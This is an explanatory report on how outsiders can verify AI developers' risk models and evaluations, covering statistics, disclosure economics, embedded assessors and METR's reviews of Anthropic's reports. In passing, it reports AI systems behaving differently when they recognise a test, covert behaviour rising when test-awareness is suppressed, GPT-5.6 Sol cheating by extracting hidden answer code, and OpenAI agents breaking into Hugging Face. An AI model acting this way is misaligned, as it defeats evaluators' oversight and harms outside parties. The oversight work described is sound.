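A developer can also tune a system until it passes, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) takes into account. Suppose a developer tests 14 versions, each with a failure rate right at the bound and so a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 51%. If the auditor sees only the passing run, the result looks like strong evidence of safety, so the auditor needs to know about the other 13 versions too.

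Criminals choose their requests deliberately, and an attacker who finds one wording that gets past a filter will use it again and may share it. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 random requests is therefore little help in predicting how long the filter would hold up against 200 criminal groups.

### When the system recognises the test

More trials don't help if the system behaves differently during tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that some systems can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside its models and found them in about 26% of problems in one coding test and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In a different evaluation, its Claude Opus 4.7 remarked on being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts. These figures come from different tests and aren't directly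 comparable, but they suggest that a verifier who only reads transcripts may miss many cases.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an average score can't reveal whether a system behaves differently in tests and in use. A system that always behaves safely in tests and never in use would score 50% on an even mix of test-like and ordinary conditions. So would a system that behaves safely half the time in both. In their worked example, a system deceives its operators in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If being tested suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%. They chose the 20 points for illustration, and for most systems nobody knows the real figure.

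The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a system's behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI systems that control robots, examined hazardous tasks where the system's reasoning was visible. That reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and in 6% of episodes where the system acted step by step and saw the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion and in 39% of the others. The tasks may partly explain this gap, since an obviously dangerous request could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, the system reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, but it still did the hazardous task.

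Experiments that directly change whether a model recognises a test are better evidence than these correlations. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work where adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. These results may differ partly because researchers measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

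A verifier can give the system the same tasks twice, once styled as a test and once as ordinary use, and compare the results. This requires a realistic imitation of ordinary use, which does not exist for some tasks, such as competition puzzles.

### Recomputing the result

Tests of the AI system cover only some of the risk model's inputs, so a verifier also has to test the model itself. The easiest check is to recompute the result from the agreed inputs. This can catch typing errors, outdated values and software that doesn't match its documentation.

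To recompute the developer's result, a verifier needs each expert's answers, not just their averages. Suppose the agreed inputs in the invented example came from two experts, one who expected 20 attacks per group and 10% success, and another who expected 10 attacks and 6% success. Their averages are 15 attacks and 8%, as before, which give $280 million of added damage. But SaferAI's method keeps each expert's answers together, and the two resulting forecasts average $320 million. A verifier who had only the averages would get $280 million and might wrongly conclude that the developer had made a mistake.

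Errors in the inputs themselves will survive any recalculation.

### Looking for missing scenarios

In a risk model, a scenario that nobody thought of effectively has a probability of zero. Engineers often add a "leak" term to such models, a small probability that the harm happens in some way the model leaves out. For example, if criminals have two independent ways into a network, with a 30% and a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 44%. A 10% leak raises it to about 50%. Murray and colleagues set the leak in their model to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they haven't covered every path.

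A verifier can look for missing scenarios by writing a list before reading the developer's and then comparing the two. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If the developer lists 12 scenarios, the verifier lists 10, and six appear on both lists, the standard estimate is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 scenarios in total. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are missing from both. The true number missing is probably higher, because some scenarios are obvious to everyone, which inflates the overlap.

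Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried a search of this kind in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers don't intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm. The six reviewers, some of them from SaferAI, spent about four person-months on the case. They drew up their own routes to harm and looked for counter-examples.

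The reviewers found two cases in the history of ordinary software. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required stealth. The CrowdStrike case shows that a single change can do enormous damage if it passes ordinary controls. The Knight Capital case is weaker because the loss fell below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion or large numbers of casualties. Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily a system could cause such harm on purpose.

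Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers do their own analysis before looking at the developer's, to avoid following its line of thought. Barrett's team had read DeepMind's case first, so the team's own search was not fully independent.

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next test session will reveal a new kind of failure in the AI system itself. If 80 kinds of failure have each turned up exactly once in 1,000 sessions, that chance is about 80 in 1,000, or 8%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to give an upper limit that stays valid even if a tester checks it after every session and stops as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit would not stay valid under those conditions.

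The method was tested on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. By comparison, 30 runs without a failure are enough to support an overall failure rate below 10%.

The method requires sessions drawn from real use, or from a source that differs from real use in a known way. It also gives a deleted file the same weight as a disaster. Someone also has to decide which failures count as the same kind. If the developer and the auditor agree on a few broad categories, new kinds will soon stop appearing, and the estimate will look reassuring.

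### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how much the result moves. In the invented example, a careful analyst might defend 12 attacks per group instead of 15, and 6.5% success instead of 8%:

200 × 12 × 0.065 × $2 million = $312 million a year

Subtracting the $200 million baseline leaves $112 million of added damage. The agreed inputs give $280 million, which is over the $250 million tolerance, so two defensible choices have reversed the decision, and either alone would have been enough. This table shows the added damage for a wider range of inputs.

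| Attacks per group | 6.5% succeed | 8% succeed | 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $112 million | $184 million | $280 million |
| 15 | $190 million | $280 million | $400 million |
| 18 | $268 million | $376 million | $520 million |

Three of the nine results are below the tolerance and six are above it. Nobody has said how probable each combination is, so we can't infer from these counts how likely the system is to exceed the tolerance.

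The ranges are open to negotiation as well. If the developer and the auditor test only 14.5 to 15.5 attacks, the result will look stable. A verifier can avoid this by working backwards from the tolerance. The system just meets $250 million when

attacks per group × success rate = 1.125

The agreed inputs give 15 × 0.08 = 1.2, so an error of just over 6% in either one is enough to change the decision. The verifier can then check whether the evidence rules out an error that large. For a success rate estimated by nine specialists, it clearly does not.

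Changing one input at a time can also understate the uncertainty, because one mistake, such as a benchmark score that is too low, may affect several inputs. A good sensitivity test therefore changes related inputs together. It shows which inputs matter most to the decision and where better evidence would be worth gathering, but the correct values have to come from other sources.

### Checking the steps that do happen

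A back-test compares a model's past predictions with what then happened. Banks can do this every trading day, and hurricane modellers have records of more than a century of storms. AI risk modellers have no record of catastrophes, but many of the steps that lead to one are common. Criminals send phishing emails and break into company networks every day, and a risk model contains estimates for both.

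A back-test is more informative when it covers more cases. Suppose the verifier wants to know whether the success rate has risen from 5% to 8%. In 100 recorded attacks, the two rates would produce about five and eight successes, and by chance either count could easily occur under either rate. In 1,000 attacks, the expected counts are 50 and 80, give or take about 8, which is a clear difference. The records also have to include failed attacks. Companies often don't report or even notice those, and leaving them out makes the success rate look higher than it is.

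Murray and colleagues identify a prediction that outsiders could check. One of their models implies that double-extortion ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them, should rise substantially once AI systems solve nearly all of the BountyBench hacking tasks. The rise should be large enough for security firms to notice. If attacks per group stayed flat, that would count against the model.

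A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI systems, criminals and defences are all changing at once. Murray and colleagues recommend recording the best open and the best closed AI systems at each date, since criminals can use either. A model can also look wrong because people acted on it. If the developer strengthens its filters in response to a warning and the predicted attacks don't happen, the verifier has to know about that change before judging the forecast.

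Developers don't have to wait as long to back-test predictions of how often their own systems misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes having a new model continue users' conversations with an earlier one, and compares the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use. In six of nine categories of forbidden content, the predictions were more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts. Among categories whose real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they were more accurate in only two of five, which the paper attributes partly to a constant bias in the simulation.

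This is useful evidence about one link in a risk model, but it doesn't test how many criminals there are or what damage they do. Even accurate predictions of every common step wouldn't show that the steps combine as the model assumes.

### Building a second model

Changing 15 attacks to 12 explores uncertainty about a parameter, which is a number inside the model. There is also uncertainty about the model's structure, meaning which factors it contains and how they fit together. The invented model multiplies four factors and assumes that there are 200 criminal groups whatever the success rate. If easier crime attracts more criminals, that structure is wrong. Suppose the number of groups grows half as fast as the success rate. The success rate rises by 60%, from 5% to 8%, so the number of groups rises by 30%, to 260:

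260 × 15 × 0.08 × $2 million = $624 million a year

The added damage is then $424 million. A verifier who varied only the success rate in the agreed model would miss this, because the model's formula doesn't connect the success rate to the number of groups.

A challenger model, a second model of the same risk built independently, can reveal such assumptions if its structure is different. For example, one challenger could start from total insurance losses and work down. Another could identify the most expensive steps in an attack and estimate how far AI reduces their cost, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes.

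If the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the gap between their results is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty about model structure. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both models may rely on the same faulty data. Suppose both modellers take the figure of 200 groups from the same security firm, and the firm missed another 50. The true added damage is $350 million, but both models can still produce $280 million, even if they use different formulas.

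SaferAI's own checks show how weak such agreement can be as evidence. Its language-model "experts" estimated uplift from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the language model is consistent, but it made both sets of estimates, and both benchmarks measure similar skills. In another check, its estimates closely followed those of one group of human specialists but not those of a second group. Murray and colleagues themselves point out that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

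A challenger model is most useful when its builders use different data, choose their own structure and finish before they see the agreed result. Building one this way is expensive, and no AI developer is known to have commissioned a challenger model from outsiders to inform a release decision.

### Asking different experts

Another test is to put the same questions to new experts who haven't seen the first answers, so that those answers can't influence theirs. This shows how much a result depends on who was on the panel.

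SaferAI's March 2025 pilot came close to such a test because it used two separate groups. On the hardest task, the five specialists' answers ranged from 38% to 75%. If the whole field is that divided, two new panels of five would differ by more than 10 percentage points about 40% of the time by chance. A verifier shouldn't read too much into a moderate difference between small panels, or into a close match.

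To keep the repeat blind, the organisers have to withhold the first panel's answers, its reasoning and the developer's preferred value from the new experts. They should also collect individual answers before any discussion. Even then, the new experts may share the first panel's blind spots. If the briefing pack contains only evidence from hacking competitions, both panels will have to guess how closely competitions resemble real crime. A verifier could give some of the new experts different evidence to find out how much the pack affects their answers.

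A full repeat is expensive, since SaferAI estimates that one risk model takes experts up to a month of part-time work. A verifier with little money could repeat only the one or two questions that sensitivity analysis has shown to affect the result most.

### Are such numbers falsely precise?

Some people doubt that anyone should put numbers on unprecedented harms. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision, especially in comparisons between different kinds of risk. For some risks, such as losing control of an AI system, there is no relevant history to calibrate a number against, and harms to human rights may be hard to express as numbers.

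Barrett and colleagues had similar doubts when they weighed DeepMind's test results. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They graded the answers in words rather than as ratios because they judged that the numbers would be too subjective and that the tests overlapped too much. A ratio also would not have settled the main disagreement, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The results gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

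The usual reply is that a developer who releases a system has already judged its risk acceptable, and nobody can check that estimate unless it is written down. Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast of "significantly" more damage, unlike a forecast of ten times more, is very hard to prove wrong. Numbers also make weaknesses easier to spot. Suppose a safety argument depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, which a reader might miss if each claim were described only as "highly likely". Raising that chance to 95% would require about 99.5% confidence in each claim.

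Some researchers compromise by using broad bands, each covering a factor of ten. Both the $280 million estimate and the $250 million tolerance would then fall between $100 million and $1 billion, which fairly reflects the model's imprecision. But a change from $110 million to $900 million would also stay within that band.

The reply is a convincing argument for writing estimates down, but it doesn't justify using a rough estimate to make a fine distinction. In the invented example, reasonable inputs give anything from $112 million to $520 million, so an honest verifier would have to report that the model can't show whether the system meets a tolerance of $250 million. Outsiders also can't check a written estimate unless the developer releases the inputs and calculation behind it, because a figure of $280 million on its own is almost as hard to check as the word "acceptable".

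## What does the developer know that the auditor and the verifier do not?

The $280 million estimate in the invented example depends on the developer's own tests, and the developer knows more about those tests than it has to disclose. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows relevant facts that another does not. An agreed risk model has two such gaps. The auditor knows less than the developer because the auditor sees only the records and people that the developer makes available. The verifier and everyone else who relies on the auditor's conclusion know less than the auditor, because auditors usually sign confidentiality agreements and can't publish everything they have seen.

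METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to indicate wherever a conclusion draws on non-public evidence. Readers therefore know which conclusions depend on that evidence, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

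A confidentiality agreement can cover the conclusions too. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before it was published. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

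### Facts that would change the risk model

In the invented example, the auditor could miss any of these facts:

- The developer already uses a stronger system internally, so the 8% success rate describes a product that it will soon replace.
- The developer's testers got past the filters in an early test, and the final report covers only a later, easier one.
- One of the developer's AI agents broke into an outside company's network during an exercise, which suggests that it is better at hacking than its scores indicate.
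- The training data contained the benchmark's tasks, so the score overstates the system's skill.
- The testers spent two days trying to draw out the system's hacking ability, while a criminal group could spend months.

Contaminated training data would lower the risk estimate, so the developer has a reason to mention it, whereas the other facts would raise the estimate.

The testers' effort is especially hard to judge from the test result, so an auditor needs to know how long they tried and which tools they used, or be able to repeat the test.

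Auditors also can't ask about an incident they have never heard of. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, claims this was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that count is right, an auditor who knew only about Hugging Face had no reason to request the records of the other 79.

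Even full records are of little use without time to read them. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

### Reporting the best of several test runs

Suppose the true success rate in the invented example is 8%, and the developer estimates it from a run of 200 simulated attacks. Chance alone will typically move the result by about 1.9 percentage points, since √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.019. If the developer repeats the run and gives the auditor only the lowest result, the estimate tends to fall with each extra run.

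| Runs made | Lowest result, on average | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | $280 million |
| 2 | 6.9% | about $215 million |
| 5 | 5.8% | about $150 million |
| 10 | 5.2% | about $110 million |

Two runs are enough to bring the average result below the $250 million tolerance. Pooling five runs instead would give the developer 1,000 attacks and a typical error of only 0.9 points. So extra testing can make the estimate better or worse, depending on which results the developer passes on.

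This can happen without anyone intending it. If one run gives 11%, the team may look for a fault, find one and repeat the run, but accept a run that gives 6% without looking for faults.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the system cheated. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and considers none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, so a report with only the 11.3-hour figure would have been defensible, but its readers would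 not have known how much the result depended on that choice.

An auditor can guard against selective reporting by asking the developer to register every run before it starts and to explain why it later leaves any run out.

### When silence is bad news

If a developer withholds a result, outsiders might assume the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why that assumption is sometimes correct.

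Suppose a developer's system adds $100, $200, $300, $400 or $500 million of damage a year, with equal probability. Each developer knows its own figure and can either prove it or stay silent. If everyone stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, $300 million. Developers at $100 million and $200 million would therefore publish to show they are below it. The average among the silent developers is now $400 million, so those at $300 million publish as well. That raises the average to $450 million, and developers at $400 million publish too. Only those at $500 million have nothing to gain by publishing, so outsiders can infer their figure from their silence. Economists call this unravelling.

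The argument holds only if outsiders can check a published figure, publishing costs nothing, and everybody knows the developer has the figure. Outsiders must also reason in this way, and many people don't. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in 2012 that keeping a film from critics before its release raised its US box office revenue by 10–30%. Some filmgoers apparently did not take the missing reviews as a sign of poor quality.

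Confidentiality undermines the argument because it gives developers with good results a reason to stay silent too. Suppose that half of all developers, whatever their figure, can't publish it without exposing trade secrets. The silent group then includes half of those at $100 million, $200 million and $300 million, and all of those at $400 million and $500 million. Its average is about $343 million, so a developer at $400 million would only harm itself by publishing. Silence raises an outsider's estimate of the chance that a developer exceeds the $250 million tolerance only from 60% to 71%.

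Silence is more informative when fewer developers have an innocent reason for staying silent. If only a tenth of developers had such a reason, those at $400 million would publish when they could, and the silent group would average $429 million.

AI developers do have innocent reasons for withholding information. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that malicious people could use some of its safety information, and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave similar reasons for the redactions that limited METR's November report on the company, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

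The same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. For example, a verifier would need an explanation of why a system is so good at hacking, but that explanation would also help competitors and criminals. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap has led to disputes between developers and reviewers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

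An auditor who has seen the withheld fact can at least tell outsiders whether it matters, so those who trust the auditor don't have to guess. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, the reviewers state that they know of no redacted information that was important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

### What assessors could see and publish in late 2026

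In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's. These assessors resemble the auditor in the invented example, although their task is to examine the developer, not to agree a risk model with it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what such assessors should see or how they should report it. The terms were therefore open to negotiation, and Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

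Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA, they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

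METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the middle level, assessors see less but can still publish without approval, subject to similar redactions. At the lowest level, they investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its review is the closest of these projects to a check on a model of criminal misuse, and SecureBio has the weakest publication rights, which Anthropic has said it will consider expanding after the review.

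OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations' work mostly concerns alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | What limits its publications |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
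| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which models learn from rewards | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

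None of these four assignments covers how much a model helps criminals, so they would give a verifier little evidence about the 8% success rate in the invented example.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team ran a test five times and reported one result. If Apollo finds the other four results in the logs, it can publish them. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers still wouldn't know whether the missing fact was trivial or serious.

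The nonprofit Transluce describes the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and with selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

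Transluce could learn that an unreleased model behaves worse than the released ones and be unable to publish the result. It would report the finding to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted version. That committee is part of OpenAI's governance and can't replace an outside verifier, although Transluce describes it as independent.

Assessors' findings may also reach the public late. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable if a finding would help attackers, but outsiders keep relying on the old estimate in the meantime.

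On paper, METR has wider access at Anthropic than any of the four assessors has at OpenAI, but METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything, whereas Transluce has editorial control of its report apart from the two restrictions in the table. The description of METR's terms comes from Anthropic, while Apollo and Transluce published their own descriptions.

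### The dispute over OpenAI's limits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell outside researchers what they are missing. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

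Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI had fired him by then, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he has first-hand knowledge of an outside investigation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. The most telling confirmation is from Transluce, which took the job and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

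OpenAI replied that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It said that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told the US broadcaster NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. That only partly answers the complaint, because the assessors still have to ask the company they are assessing.

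In early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the assessors, joined the critics. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's scope as covering only one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could request more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell where the limit on access lies.

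Nightingale's researchers think Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would be useful if people read it correctly, but they may remember only that six outsiders spent four months at OpenAI and found nothing wrong.

### Checking evidence without publishing it

The reasons for keeping evidence from the public apply less strongly to a verifier who can keep it secret. The simplest arrangement is a second reviewer who signs the same confidentiality agreement as the auditor, reads the same evidence and publishes only a verdict. In the invented example, this reviewer could confirm that nine specialists gave the answers behind the 8% success rate.

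A second reviewer makes it harder for an auditor to overlook or hide an error in the evidence. But if the developer kept a failed test from the auditor, the reviewer won't see it either. The agreement has to let the reviewer publish a disagreement. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent reviewer was satisfied or had objected and been overruled.

A secure data room is a guarded office or closed computer system where the verifier can search records and run calculations, but can take away only what the developer has cleared. For example, the verifier could recompute the $280 million from each expert's answers and take away only the result.

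That calculation doesn't prove that the data room contains every record. The verifier can look for missing records by comparing the data room with records kept for another purpose, such as a computing supplier's bills. If the bills show five runs of the hacking test and the data room contains one, the developer needs to explain the other four. This check is much weaker if the developer owns the computers and keeps the usage records.

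Neither method prevents a developer from changing the model after seeing the results, but a time-stamped commitment can reveal such a change. Before the tests, the developer records the risk model, its inputs, its tolerance and the planned tests in a file, and adds a long random number. It then runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short "fingerprint", and publishes the fingerprint with the date. Later, it gives the file to the verifier, who repeats the calculation. If somebody has changed a figure from 8% to 7%, the fingerprints won't match. The random number prevents outsiders from finding the secret inputs by guessing them and checking each guess against the published fingerprint.

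A match shows that the file existed by the published date. It doesn't show that the model was sound, or that the developer had not already run the tests in private. The developer could also publish ten fingerprints for files with ten different tolerances, and later disclose only the file whose tolerance its system meets. A public register that accepts only one fingerprint per system would make this harder.

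A developer that dislikes the results could also refuse to open the file. Outsiders would then have good reason to assume the worst, because confidentiality is a poor excuse for withholding the file from a verifier who has promised to keep it secret.

The verifier may also doubt that the test answers came from the right AI system. A developer could address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the secret numbers that determine how the model responds. For each test answer, it then gives the verifier a proof that a model with those weights gives that answer to that question.

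The time needed to produce proofs has been a serious obstacle. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, a system that needed up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 30,000 clean runs that support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take one machine more than ten months. A faster alternative is to use secure chips that sign a record of which model they ran, but the verifier then has to trust the chips' manufacturer.

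Even a perfect proof covers only the answers the developer supplies it for. To show that customers use the same model, the developer would also have to supply proofs for the answers customers receive, along with separate evidence about the filters around the model. A proof also doesn't show how many other tests the developer ran. If the developer ran ten tests and reported only the lowest result, it could prove that this result came from the right model, but the auditor would still receive an estimate of about 5.2% when the true rate was 8%.

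## What have outside reviews of a developer's risk reports found?

A risk report gives a developer's argument and evidence for how large the risks from its models are. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews are the closest AI has come to a check on an agreed risk model, although Anthropic wrote the reports alone. Anthropic also stated its main conclusions in words such as "very low", so METR had no figure like the $280 million estimate to recompute.

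### Sabotage risk, October 2025 and March 2026

Anthropic's first risk report, a pilot from the summer of 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord. Anthropic argued that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with this assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the review, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material with METR, which had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations.

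METR had both the full and public drafts, so it could see what readers of the public version would miss. A reviewer who gets only the full text can judge the argument, but can't easily tell how much of the supporting evidence the public will see.

Anthropic also claimed that its assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope. METR could examine the evidence on Opus 4 and 4.1, but nobody could yet test the future models. The claim about them holds only if the scope is narrow enough and somebody notices when a new model falls outside it.

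In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a new sabotage report for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and METR (2026) published a review of it on 12 March. Anthropic gave METR a version with five passages that the public one omits. METR also had its own time-horizon measurements of Opus 4.6 and several earlier Claude models, and preliminary results from tests it had not released. It made the time-horizon measurements for other purposes, but they informed its view of what the models could do and how prone they were to cheat. METR's own evidence adds more than a second reading of Anthropic's report would, because Anthropic did not select it.

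### Automated research, May 2026

Anthropic also published a broader risk report in February 2026, and METR reviewed its section on automated research and development (R&D). The worry is that AI systems could take over developing better AI, so that dangerous abilities appear faster than people can prepare for them. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field.

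METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Much of its criticism concerned Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

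A hypothetical survey shows why the first two faults matter. Suppose a developer asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 say no. By the 3/n rule, up to 15% of the wider staff might still say yes. The question also gives little early warning. A model that can do a tenth of a researcher's work and one that can do four fifths of it would both get 20 noes, so the developer would see no change until the model was nearly able to do the whole job.

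METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. In a survey of 20 people, this would hardly change the result. But most readers rely on the summary, and a verifier who had only the summary could not find such an error.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before it could do that research alone. Better survey data would not have fixed this, because it is the same kind of fault as leaving the 50 new criminal groups out of the invented model. By November, this omission had become the main subject of METR's work at Anthropic.

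Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. If it had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model was incapable of R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated R&D in any of them.

That reasoning is sound, but much of it relies on evidence that existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. A company still deciding whether to release a system doesn't have three months of public use to check for reports of disaster. The absence of public reports is also fairly weak evidence, since a company that had automated much of its research might well keep quiet about it, so METR's own tests are the stronger evidence.

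METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, change the framing and offer finer answer options. It also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

### Original and updated reviews

METR published its March and May reviews in two versions each because Anthropic revised its reports during the reviews. In March, one version covered the sabotage report of 11 February and the other covered a revision METR received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision in content, though not necessarily word for word. An appendix to both reviews listed the differences between them.

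In May, METR again published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. In both, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommended that people read the original.

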